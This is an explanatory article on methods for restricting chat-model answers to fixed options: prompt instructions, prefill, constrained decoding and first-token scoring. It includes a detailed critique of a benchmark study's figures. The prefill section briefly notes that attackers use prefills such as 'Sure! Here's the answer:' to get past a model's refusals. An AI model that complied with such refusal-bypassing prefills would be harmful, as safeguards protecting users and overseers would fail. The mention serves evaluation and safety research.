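# Getting short answers from chat models: instructions in the prompt versus constraints on the output

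## How a chat model's answer can be restricted

A chat model is a large language model that a developer has trained to reply to messages. It writes prose by default, but many uses call for much shorter answers, such as one letter in a multiple-choice exam, one point on a survey scale, or the word "positive" or "negative" for a product review. A program can tally these answers only if each reply can be matched to one option from a fixed list.

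An evaluator can use the prompt to ask a chat model for an answer from a fixed list, with a sentence such as "Answer only with A, B, C or D". This is an answer instruction. Methods that leave the prompt unchanged and act on the response are output-side constraints. A prefill supplies the opening words of the reply, and the model continues from them. Constrained decoding blocks every continuation that would produce an answer outside the list. First-token scoring compares the probabilities of the permitted options at the start of the response, without needing a written reply.

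Applied to the same model and the same question, these methods can return different answers. The reason lies in how a model produces text.

### Tokens, turns and the start of the reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are fixed strings of characters: a short word, a piece of a longer word, a punctuation mark. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1, a model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000, according to Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

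$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_v)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the difference by giving the same model the prompt "Once upon a time," with each method. Greedy decoding produces a stock tale about a young girl in a small village, while cautious sampling produces a story about a wise king.

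A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes how a chat template turns separate messages into that sequence. Typically, markers open and close the user's turn, and a last marker opens the assistant's turn. The reply begins immediately after this last marker. If the marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Formats differ between models, and some Llama models have no special marker before the reply.

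An answer instruction sits before the point where the reply begins. Every output-side constraint takes effect at that point or after it.

Take an invented example. A user asks a question with four options and adds "Answer only with A, B, C or D". At the first position of the reply, the model has this distribution:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 0.90 |
| A | 0.05 |
| C | 0.03 |
| B | 0.01 |
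| D | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding picks "The" and goes on to produce "The correct answer is C". The four letters together hold only 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10 of the probability, a total called the option mass. The four methods handle this case very differently.

| Method | What it changes | What access it needs | Is a permitted answer certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer instruction | The input | Any chat interface | No |
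| Prefill | The start of the reply | The ability to write inside the assistant's turn | No |
| Constrained decoding | The tokens the model may produce | Control over token selection, or a provider's structured output feature | Yes, if the reply runs to its end |
| First-token scoring | Only the reading of the probabilities | Next-token probabilities | Yes |

### Answer instruction

An instruction changes the text that the model conditions its reply on. A model trained well to follow instructions will usually shift probability towards the listed options, but every token in the vocabulary remains possible. In the invented example, "The" still came first even though the instruction was present.

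The method works anywhere, including in a chat window with no technical controls, but the evaluator must decide whether replies such as "C." or "The correct answer is C" count as permitted answers. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, accepted only the exact letter, with at most two spaces or line breaks before it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a more lenient rule. It strips leading punctuation, takes the first character of the first line if that character is a valid letter, and otherwise searches the lines from the end for a letter standing alone. Applied literally, such a rule would record the answer C for a reply that opens with "Certainly". The measured rate at which a model follows the instruction therefore depends partly on the parser.

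### Prefill

With a prefill, the evaluator places text such as "The correct option is:" directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This text becomes the start of the reply, and the model continues from it. Cappelletti and colleagues used prefills to get an answer letter without extra text. They took the technique from AI safety research, where attackers start a reply with something like "Sure! Here's the answer:" to get past a model's refusals.

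In the invented example, the model was always going to write a short preamble and then a letter. The prefill supplies the preamble, so the position under examination is now the one where the letter belongs. The distribution there might look like this (these numbers are also invented):

| Next token | Without prefill | After "The correct option is:" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.05 |
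| C | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Option mass | 0.10 | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding now gives C, as the free text did. But 0.03 of the probability is still on outputs that aren't permitted, such as a line break or the word "unclear", and this share could be much larger for another question. A prefill makes a permitted answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. It can also change the answer, because a model that would have explained first must now answer immediately.

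Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) can add a prefill, which takes one setting in the Hugging Face library. Whether a commercial model accepts a prefill depends on the provider. For example, Anthropic's Claude models no longer support prefill from version 4.6 on, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

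### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding changes the model's scores, or logits, before a token is chosen. At each step the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted answer and sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a probability of zero after softmax. Dong and colleagues point out that the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, so if token A was five times as likely as token B before the blocking, it still is afterwards.

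In the example, the software removes "The" and every other word except the four answer letters, which leaves A at 0.50, C at 0.30, and B and D at 0.10 each. Greedy decoding then picks A, and the reply has to end there. Without the restriction, the model would have written "The correct answer is C", but it could not start that sentence because "The" was blocked.

The permitted format can be much more complex than a choice of four letters. An evaluator may describe it with a regular expression (a compact pattern for strings), a schema for structured data or a formal grammar. For a regular expression, the software can compile the pattern into a small machine with a finite number of states and store the permitted tokens for each state in advance, so each step needs only a table lookup. *Structured Outputs*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, describes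 the simplest case, a setting named "choice" that restricts the output to exactly one entry from a list the evaluator supplies. Commercial providers sell a comparable function called structured output.

OpenAI's interface has also offered a looser tool on some models, a logit bias setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI warns that a word with a bias of −100 can still appear with different capitalization or as a sequence of other tokens, so the setting can discourage words but can't block everything outside a given list.

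*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes constrained decoding as a guarantee about what the decoder can emit, separate from the probabilities the model assigns. It does not guarantee that the reply will be correct or complete. A length limit can still cut off a long option in the middle.

When options are several tokens long, such as "Strongly agree" and "Somewhat agree", the software has to allow or block "Strongly" before the model has generated the rest of the phrase. It checks only whether the text so far can still become a permitted option. As *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, this check ignores how much probability the model assigns to the possible continuations, so the final choice can differ from the option with the highest overall probability.

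Evaluators often combine constrained decoding with an answer instruction. vLLM's developers recommend describing the expected format in the prompt even when the software enforces it. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) also used formatting instructions together with a restricted vocabulary in *Survey Response Generation*, which compares eight ways to obtain survey answers from models.

### First-token scoring

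In first-token scoring, the evaluator runs the model once over the prompt and selects the permitted option with the highest probability as the first token of the reply, without changing the model's output. The result is always a permitted option because only permitted options are compared. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses this method, with one pass through the model for each ordering of the options.

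To turn the raw probabilities into shares that add up to 1, the evaluator renormalises over the set of options $O$:

$$q(o) = \frac{p(o)}{\sum_{o' \in O} p(o')}$$

In the example, this gives 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50 for option A and 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30 for C. B and D get 0.10 each. Applying softmax to the logits of the four letters alone produces the same numbers, and so did the first step of constrained decoding. When each option is a single token, greedy constrained decoding and first-token scoring must choose the same option.

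Scoring therefore gives A, while the written reply gives C. Part of the problem is that "A" is also an English article. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid letter but not the answer. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct opened some replies with phrases like "A clever question!", so they had to exclude that "A" from their count of answer letters. In the invented example, suppose that four-fifths of the 0.05 on "A" belongs to sentences that start with the article. Then only 0.01 stands for option A, and C leads with 0.03. The distribution at one position cannot separate the two uses, because they are the same token and differ only in the text that follows.

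The other part of the trouble is the 0.90 on "The", which renormalisation throws away. A renormalised 0.50 could come from a letter that held half of all the probability or from one that held a millionth. The option mass records what the renormalised score conceals. Guo and colleagues define it for a prompt $c$ (everything up to the start of the reply) as

$$\mu(c) = \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid c)$$

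where $T$ is the set of first tokens of the permitted options, each counted once. If the options are longer than one token, $\mu$ is normally an upper limit on the probability of the complete options, since "Strongly" might continue in a way that matches none of them.

Cappelletti and colleagues use a related measure, the first-token validity rate, which is the share of questions on which the most probable first token is a permitted option. The example question would count as a failure because its most probable first token is "The". The two measures usually agree, but they can differ. If C has a probability of 0.30, the other letters share 0.10, and the rest is spread thinly over hundreds of words, the top token is valid even though the option mass is only 0.40. Cappelletti and colleagues found that invalid first tokens are common in several models.

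The method also requires care with tokens. One answer may have several spellings, such as "A", "a" and "A" with a space before it, and each may be a separate token, so *Counting on Thinking* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all accepted spellings. Several options can also share a first token, in which case a first-token score cannot distinguish them. Guo and colleagues found that the digits 1 to 5, written with a leading space, all began with the same space token on seven of the eleven models they checked. Single letters are safer; *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that each letter from A to J was one token in every main tokeniser it used.

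The main obstacle is access to the model's probabilities. An open-weight model exposes the whole distribution. Commercial interfaces that return probabilities commonly give only those of the 20 most likely tokens, and some interfaces return none. *MORABLES* (2025) could get probabilities for GPT-4o but not for Claude 3.5 or Gemini Flash 2.0. If an option is missing from the top 20, the evaluator has to assume a probability for it. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives each missing option a capped share of the leftover probability and then renormalises. If no usable option appears in the top 20, it assigns equal probability to all of them, which produces a valid distribution but contains no information about the model's preferences. Ahnert and colleagues include a method that avoids missing options by blocking all other tokens before reading the probabilities,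 combining constrained decoding with scoring.

### Models that think before they reply

Many recent models write thinking tokens before the visible reply. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes their output as a think phase and then an answer phase, separated by a closing marker. The markers vary by model. The *Reasoning Parser* page in the documentation for SGLang, another program for running models, lists one pair for the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, a different pair for Kimi and a third format for OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS.

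In such a model, the first generated token belongs to the reasoning. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) quotes typical openings such as "So, the user asked..." and "I need to...". Comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that position is therefore pointless, even though it produces a score. Constrained decoding that permits only those four letters would prevent the model from reasoning at all.

The solution is to apply the constraint, or read the probabilities, after the thinking ends. Ahnert and colleagues read them at the first token after the reasoning, and *Counting on Thinking* does the same. These probabilities depend on the preceding reasoning, which may differ between runs when sampling is used, so one reading no longer captures everything the model might answer. For constrained decoding, SGLang's *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models* describes a setting that lifts the restrictions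 inside the thinking section and enforces them on the rest. This works only if the software recognises the marker that ends the thinking section. vLLM warns that with Qwen3 Coder models the constraint may switch off if the software fails to separate the reasoning from the reply.

Some evaluators skip the thinking instead. *Do Stop Me Now* inserts an empty thinking block, an opening marker followed immediately by a closing one, and reads the next token. *When2Think* (2026) uses the same layout for replies without reasoning. The first token the model generates is then part of the answer, but the model is tested in a mode that its users may never see. Skipping the thinking isn't always possible. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6.1 Sol does not support the "none" or "minimal" settings for reasoning effort.

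When an evaluator prefills a thinking model's visible reply, the Hugging Face library closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot go on reasoning inside it. An evaluator who adds "The correct option is:" to control the format may not realize that this also removes the model's chance to work out the answer. Anthropic disallowed the combination, and its guide *Prefill Claude's response*, written before the company withdrew prefill, stated that prefill did not work with extended thinking.

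The same issue arises with models that have no thinking phase if the prompt asks them to reason step by step in the visible reply. The answer then comes in the last line, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* observes that first-token probabilities do not measure it.

### What makes one method better than another

Validity is the share of replies that are a permitted option. For constrained decoding and first-token scoring, it is close to 100% by construction, so a high figure is not an achievement and does not show how much the method had to change the model's output. For an instruction or a prefill, validity is an empirical result.

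Accuracy is the share of answers that match an answer key. Opinion questions have no answer key, so studies of simulated surveys, such as the one by Ahnert and colleagues, compare the model's answers with those of human respondents.

Agreement with the free-text answer is the share of questions on which the method returns the option that the model would have given in its own words. To measure it, the evaluator lets the model write freely and then extracts the option from the text, by hand or with a second model. People often confuse agreement with accuracy, which is measured against the answer key. In the invented example, first-token scoring gives A and the free text gives C. If the correct answer is C, the scoring fails on both measures, but if it is A, the scoring is accurate and still differs from what the model would have told a user. A study of how a chatbot treats its users needs agreement,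 whereas accuracy may be enough for someone who wants labels for a dataset.

An answer is stable under rewording if it stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for running questionnaires on models, supports reversed option lists, typing errors, synonyms and full paraphrases. Ahnert and colleagues present each option list in four versions, as full text or as letters, each in the original and reversed order. Stability is worth having, but it is a poor basis for ranking methods on its own. A method that always returned the letter A would pass every paraphrase test, and only reversing the options would expose it.

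The methods take different amounts of computing time and money. First-token scoring needs a single pass through the model, and a prefill adds a few tokens to that pass. Constrained decoding has to check the vocabulary at every step, but most of this checking can be done in advance. Dong and colleagues report that for Llama 3.1 and a common data format, less than 1% of tokens needed checking while the model ran. A free-text answer takes the most time and money, because the model must write its whole reply and a person or program must then read it. Thinking tokens narrow these differences, because the model has to finish its reasoning before it can give even a one-letter answer.

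## A direct comparison on eight models and fourteen benchmarks

Cappelletti and colleagues ran the most direct test of an instruction against a prefill and posted their results in May 2025. They gave eight open-weight chat models the questions from fourteen multiple-choice benchmarks under three conditions: no help, an answer instruction, and a prefill. Their original title used the term "prefilling attack" because the technique originated in safety research. They changed this to "output prefilling" for a pattern recognition conference in Lyon in August 2026.

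On average, the prefill raised accuracy for every model, whereas the instruction raised it for four models and lowered it for the other four. The tables support ranking the prefill above the instruction, although some of the published figures contradict each other. The experiment also doesn't test whether the instruction gets the model to write a valid reply, which is an instruction's main purpose.

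### The set-up

The models were Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen-2-7B from Alibaba, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B from Google, Zephyr-7B from Hugging Face, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B from Mistral AI, and Phi-4-14B from Microsoft. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. All are small by current standards, and none generates thinking tokens before its reply.

Of the fourteen benchmarks, MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, RACE tests reading comprehension, and OpenBookQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain science questions. Social IQa, Moral Stories and CommonsenseQA ask about everyday situations. Story Cloze and HellaSwag ask for the best continuation of a text, and MC-TACO asks about time, such as how long an event usually lasts. MathQA contains maths problems, and LogiQA contains logic problems.

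In the instruction condition, the researchers appended "Please answer only with [OPTIONS LIST]" to the prompt, with the options filled in. In the prefill condition, they started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They used first-token scoring in all three conditions, so even a model that ignored the instruction got a score.

Cappelletti and colleagues wanted to fix two problems with first-token scoring. They call it misalignment when the most probable first token is not an option, and misinterpretation when that token is a valid letter but belongs to an ordinary sentence, such as the article "A". Wang, Ma and colleagues had already shown in *My Answer is C* that first tokens and written answers often disagree. A prefill should help with both problems, since neither a preamble nor the article "A" is likely to follow "my answer is:".

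### Accuracy with the instruction and with the prefill

The mean gain from the prefill over plain scoring ranged from 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers do not report the same means for the instruction, but readers can calculate them from the results for each benchmark. The main table omits one baseline, Llama's on HellaSwag, which the supplement lists as 52.2%.

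| Model | Instruction: mean change | Prefill: mean change | Prefill: median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.8 | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | −1.2 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemma-7B | +8.0 | +15.6 | +20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +23.1 | +27.2 | +26.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | −4.0 | +3.7 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.0 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −4.1 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | +3.7 | +6.8 | +3.6 |

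All values are in percentage points. The instruction column covers all fourteen benchmarks, but the two prefill columns exclude ARC-Challenge, so the value for Gemma-2-9B is 27.2 here instead of 25.9.

The two Gemma models account for most of the large gains. Gemma-2-9B scored 31.8% on SciQ with plain scoring, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 98.3% with the prefill. On ARC-Easy it went from 38.6% to 96.6%. Plain scoring clearly missed knowledge that the model had. The instruction worked nearly as well for this model, with a mean gain of 23.1 points.

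The other six models already worked reasonably well without help. On average, the prefill raised their scores by about 3.9 points, while the instruction lowered them by about 1.5. Even for these models, much of the prefill's gain came from a few benchmarks. Mistral-Nemo rose from 51.6% to 76.4% on HellaSwag, which is almost two-thirds of its total improvement, and Zephyr got half of its total from MC-TACO, where it rose from 69.1% to 93.3%. On a typical benchmark, the prefill gave Qwen or Mistral-Nemo less than one point.

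The prefill rarely lowered accuracy. Across the 104 combinations of the eight models and thirteen benchmarks, accuracy rose in 93, stayed the same in four and fell in seven. Most of the falls were tiny. The exception was Gemma-7B on Moral Stories, where accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

Cappelletti and colleagues conclude that the prefill consistently outperforms the instruction. Its mean accuracy is higher for all eight models, but the instruction did better for Phi-4 on RACE, Llama on MC-TACO and Gemma-2 on Moral Stories. In the last two cases, the prefill had raised accuracy by only 0.4 and 1.4 points, so a small gain was enough for the instruction to do better. The RACE result looks more interesting, but it depends on a doubtful number.

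### Ten wordings of the prefill, and figures that changed places

The doubt comes from a test of the prefill's wording. The researchers tried ten versions, including the default, ranging from "I choose:" to long sentences about careful reflection. They reported the average accuracy and its standard deviation for each model and benchmark.

Most averages over the ten wordings were close to the default result, with a standard deviation of around one point or less, so the exact phrase usually matters little. But on Moral Stories the standard deviation was 7.1 points for Gemma-7B and 9.0 for Mistral-Nemo, and on MC-TACO it was about 10 for Phi-4. Gemma-7B's fall on Moral Stories shrinks by almost half when the ten-wording average of 70.4% replaces the default's 64.3%. An evaluator who tests one phrase on one benchmark could therefore get an unrepresentative score.

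For Zephyr and Phi-4, however, the default results and the averages on three benchmarks look like this:

| Benchmark | Zephyr, default wording | Zephyr, average of ten | Phi-4, default wording | Phi-4, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 87.3 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 98.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| LogiQA | 40.6 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 40.4 |

Each model's default result is almost exactly the other model's average, which cannot happen by chance. None of ten values can be more than three standard deviations from their average, and on RACE the standard deviation was about 0.3 points for both models. Each default result should therefore be within one point of its own model's average, but it is almost 14 points away.

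The simplest explanation is that the two models' default figures were swapped on these three benchmarks. Switching them back would also make the scores more plausible, since a 14-billion-parameter model from late 2024 should beat an older 7-billion one on reading comprehension. The researchers instead take the LogiQA gap for Phi-4 as evidence that the default wording isn't always the best choice.

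If the figures were swapped, Phi-4's prefill result on RACE is about 87%, not 73.4%, and what looks like the instruction's best win may disappear. If the two models' plain-scoring results on these benchmarks were also swapped, but their instruction results were not, Zephyr's mean change from the instruction would be about −2.5 instead of −4.0, and Phi-4's would be +2.2 instead of +3.7. The overall ranking would stay the same.

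### Two odd patterns in the instruction results

On ARC-Easy, the instruction lowered accuracy by about 12 to 30 points for six of the eight models. This benchmark consists of easy science questions, and most of the models score around 90% or higher on it without help. Nothing about the task suggests why asking for a letter should lower accuracy so much on this benchmark in particular, and the researchers offer no explanation. A fall of that size on one benchmark lowers a model's mean over all fourteen by 0.9 to 2.1 points. That could account for all of a change like Qwen's −1.2, but not for the −4 points of Ministral or Mistral-Nemo.

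On MathQA, by contrast, the instruction changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, or one question in a thousand, on any of the eight models. The same instruction changed accuracy on other benchmarks by tens of points.

Part of this has a harmless explanation. MathQA has five options, so guessing gives 20%, and six of the eight models scored between 23.1% and 25.0% with plain scoring. A model that picks the same letter nearly every time would score in this range, and an instruction might not change which letter it picks. But Qwen started at 29.8% and Gemma-2 at 27.8%, which suggests that their answers depended at least a little on the questions, and their scores did not change either. The instruction may never have been added to the prompt on this benchmark, or the baseline results may have been entered in the instruction rows by mistake.

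If so, the comparison is unfair to the instruction, because MathQA is one of the benchmarks where the prefill helped most. The prefill raised Phi-4's MathQA score from 25.0% to 45.0%, which adds 1.4 points to the model's mean over fourteen benchmarks. The prefill's total lead over the instruction on Phi-4 is only about three points. MathQA matters much less for most other models.

### Would the model have written a letter?

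The accuracy figures so far are based only on the option tokens. In a second analysis, Cappelletti and colleagues recorded the most probable first token from the whole vocabulary. They used this to calculate the first-token validity rate with and without the prefill on four benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU | OpenBookQA | Social IQa | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 → 99.3 | 20.4 → 99.8 | 69.6 → 99.9 | 2.4 → 100.0 |
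| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 → 97.0 | 93.8 → 100.0 | 90.9 → 99.4 | 95.7 → 99.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0 → 56.4 | 0.0 → 95.6 | 0.0 → 98.6 | 0.0 → 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 → 99.2 | 0.0 → 98.6 | 0.0 → 95.3 | 0.0 → 99.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.8 → 89.9 | 76.6 → 92.2 | 80.5 → 86.1 | 22.1 → 66.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 37.1 → 55.3 | 89.2 → 93.2 | 94.3 → 71.5 | 9.5 → 73.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 → 61.9 | 34.6 → 77.2 | 56.5 → 53.9 | 3.5 → 73.1 |
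| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 → 41.2 | 42.6 → 88.0 | 35.7 → 93.3 | 11.7 → 86.7 |

The first number in each cell is the validity rate in percent without the prefill, and the second is the rate with it.

Both Gemma models started at zero on all four benchmarks because they always opened with "The", as in "The correct answer is". The prefill supplied that preamble, and it almost completely solved the problem for Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2.

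For the others it did not. On MMLU, the prefill raised the average validity rate over the eight models from 30% to 75%, so a quarter of the replies would still have begun with something other than a letter. Phi-4 reached only 41.2%. On Social IQa, the prefill lowered validity for two models, from 94.3% to 71.5% for Ministral and from 56.5% to 53.9% for Mistral-Nemo. These two cases contradict the researchers' statement that the prefill improves validity and accuracy across all models. Scoring only the option letters would hide the drop, because by that measure both models became slightly more accurate on Social IQa.

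Under first-token scoring, a low validity rate is a poor predictor of low accuracy. Phi-4 began only 10.7% of its MMLU replies with a letter, yet plain scoring of the letters gave 76.4% accuracy. On SciQ, Llama had a validity rate of 2.4% and an accuracy of 97.1%. In these cases the letters held little probability, but the right letter usually held more than the wrong ones. With Gemma-2 on SciQ, a wrong letter often held more, and accuracy was 31.8%. Misalignment therefore lowers accuracy only when the model also ranks the letters badly, which the validity rate does not measure. Guo and colleagues later built on this validity check and on the prefill as a repair, and ran into the same difficulty.

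The second analysis also gives an accuracy figure for the whole vocabulary, which counts an answer as correct only if the most probable of all tokens is the right letter. This figure allows a check on the first set of results. Whenever the top token is a permitted option, it is also the highest-ranked option, and both ways of scoring give the same answer. They can differ only on the remaining questions:

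$$a_{\text{vocabulary}} \le a_{\text{options}} \le a_{\text{vocabulary}} + (1 - v)$$

Here $v$ is the validity rate and the two $a$ terms are the accuracies. For Llama on MMLU with the prefill, the vocabulary accuracy is 64.0% and the validity rate is 99.3%, so the accuracy over the options alone should be between 64.0% and 64.7%, but the published figure is 68.4%. On OpenBookQA, the upper limit is 81.0%, but the published figure is 84.8%.

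Nearly all the other models pass this test. Perhaps the two analyses of Llama used different wordings or treated the space before the letter differently. The discrepancy of about four points is as large as many of the gains from the prefill.

The last measure in this group deals with misinterpretation. If a model writes "A" as an answer, the reply should stop there or continue in a predictable way, for example with a full stop. If "A" is an article, almost any word can follow. Cappelletti and colleagues therefore count the different second tokens that come after a valid first token and divide by the validity rate, which gives what they call continuation diversity:

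$$CD = \frac{S}{FTVR}$$

$S$ is the number of distinct second tokens and $FTVR$ is the first-token validity rate. With the prefill, continuation diversity on MMLU fell from 4.38 to 0.05 for Llama and from 7.86 to 0.10 for Phi-4. These large drops fit the idea that the prefill turns stray letters into real answers. But because the validity rate is in the denominator, continuation diversity halves if the prefill doubles validity and the second tokens stay as varied as before. For Mistral-Nemo on MMLU, it fell from 0.19 to 0.09 while validity rose from 27.6% to 61.9%, so the rise in validity could account for the whole improvement.

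### Confidence

The researchers also checked whether the models' probabilities are a reliable measure of certainty. A model is well calibrated if answers with a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by probability and averaged the gap between probability and accuracy over the bins.

The prefill reduced this error for all four models in the main comparison. The average reduction over four benchmarks was 5.0 points for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen, 2.6 for Phi-4 and 1.3 for Mistral-Nemo. Llama improved most on Social IQa, where its error fell from 24.9 to 14.2.

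The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability of the correct answer and 1, also fell on average for each model. It rose slightly for Mistral-Nemo on OpenBookQA (45.9 to 46.3) and for Phi-4 on MMLU (36.4 to 36.6), although the researchers write that it fell in all cases.

Their explanation that the prefill makes models less overconfident cannot be the main one on OpenBookQA. With the prefill, Qwen answered 84.8% of those questions correctly but had a calibration error of 47.2 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 15.2 of those points, because only 15.2% of the answers were wrong, so the other 32 or more must come from probabilities that were too low. The prefill seems to have left Qwen ranking the options well but giving its top choice a low probability, which is strange for a model whose first token was valid on every question.

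### The comparison with free-text answers

Cappelletti and colleagues compared the prefilled answers with free text. They gave the same models the same questions and options, let them reply freely, and had a second model identify which option each reply matched. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for this step, and later added xFinder, a model for extracting answers from text.

On most benchmarks the prefill was about as accurate as free text, and sometimes more accurate, with a fraction of the computation. This is useful to someone who only wants to know how many questions a model gets right. But the researchers describe this result as alignment with what the model would naturally say, although they measured only accuracy, not how often the two methods gave the same answer. Two methods that each get 80% of questions right could still give different answers on as many as 40%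 of the questions.

The reading step may also lower the free-text scores. The researchers told the reading model to assign every reply to exactly one option, so it had to choose a letter even when a reply refused to answer or weighed two options without deciding. A wrong guess in those cases counted against free text.

The prefill did worse than free text on MathQA and ARC-Challenge. The researchers attribute this to the questions needing more advanced reasoning, which a one-token answer leaves no room for. This is convincing for MathQA, since a free reply can work through the calculation before stating the result. Even on MathQA, though, the comparison depends on the tool that extracts answers from the free text. With xFinder, free text had an advantage for only some models.

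The explanation works less well for ARC-Challenge, because other researchers got much better results there without letting the model reason. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how evaluation software handles the space before the answer letter, reports about 82% for the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, also from a single next-token reading. Cappelletti and colleagues report 60.2% for the same model. The two studies agree on MMLU, with 67.3% to 68.7% in one and 68.4% in the other, and differ by only a point or two on ARC-Easy. Since both forbid reasoning, a lack of reasoning cannot explain the gap of more than 20 points on ARC-Challenge. The gap more likely comes from how Cappelletti and colleagues prepared or scored that benchmark.

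The HellaSwag results raise a different problem. *Mind the Gap*, which used only the word "Answer:" as its prefill, reports 51.4% for Llama with the space placed before the letter. That is almost the same as the 52.2% Cappelletti and colleagues got with no prefill, whereas their own, longer prefill reached 69.0%. HellaSwag supplied some of the biggest gains from their prefill, yet the shorter one brought no such gain.

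Ending the prefill with a space can also affect accuracy. The model then has to produce a bare "C", whereas a prefill that ends with the colon lets it produce a single token containing both the space and the letter. In *Mind the Gap*, ending with the colon gave higher accuracy on MMLU for all fifteen models, usually by less than three points, and by 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. Most of the ten wordings that Cappelletti and colleagues list end with a space, so their results may understate what a prefill can do.

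### What the design leaves open

The biggest gap is that the researchers report validity for plain scoring and for the prefill, but not for the instruction. Their accuracy figures show only how the instruction changed the ranking of the letters, which is a side effect. The instruction may well have raised validity sharply while lowering accuracy by a few points, which could be a good trade for someone who reads the written replies.

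The comparison also used only one wording of the instruction, but ten of the prefill. A second wording would have been the obvious next test after the odd results on ARC-Easy.

They also did not use both methods at once, although an evaluator could easily do so. *Mind the Gap* combines them, with a system message that tells the model to reply strictly in the format "Answer: X" and a reply prefilled with "Answer:". Llama's score on MMLU was about the same with this combination as with the prefill alone in the other study, which hints that the instruction adds little to a prefill. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model on one benchmark, and the two teams used different prompts.

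The experiment cannot isolate the effect of model size, because the eight models also differ in developer, training data and release date, and no two differ in size alone. Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B belong to different generations. Ministral-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B come from the same company, and the larger one gained slightly more from the prefill, but they were trained separately. If anything, model family seems to matter more than size. Zephyr builds on an earlier Mistral model, and Zephyr, Ministral and Mistral-Nemo all stayed below 75% validity on SciQ with the prefill, while every other model reached at least 86%. On MMLU, the largest model, Phi-4, had the lowest validity with the prefill, while Qwen, one of the smallest, reached 97%.

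## How well models obey instructions about format alone

Cappelletti and colleagues measured how an answer instruction changes accuracy, but not how often models obey it. Measured rates of obedience range from almost 0% to almost 100%, even among models of similar size. Llama 2 models from 2023 often answered a request for a single letter with a preamble or a refusal, while several small models from 2025 gave a bare number almost every time a prompt asked for one. Benchmarks provide less evidence between these extremes than their number suggests, because most mix simple format requests with much harder ones and don't publish a separate score for the simple ones.

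### Four ways to ask for a letter

In *My Answer is C*, posted in February 2024, Wang and colleagues tested six chat models: Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model, and its larger Mixtral 8x7B. They used questions from MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. They asked each question ten times, shuffling the options each time.

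Every prompt told the model to read the question carefully and "select ONE of the listed options". The researchers varied what came next:

| Level | Addition to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Low | None |
| Medium | "and only give a single letter" |
| High | "and start your answer with a single letter" |
| Example | A sample question with placeholder options, ending in "Answer: C" |

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which first-token scoring and the model's written reply give different options. It doesn't measure how many replies obeyed the instruction. Another model, trained on hand-labelled replies, identified the option chosen in each written reply and was right 99% of the time.

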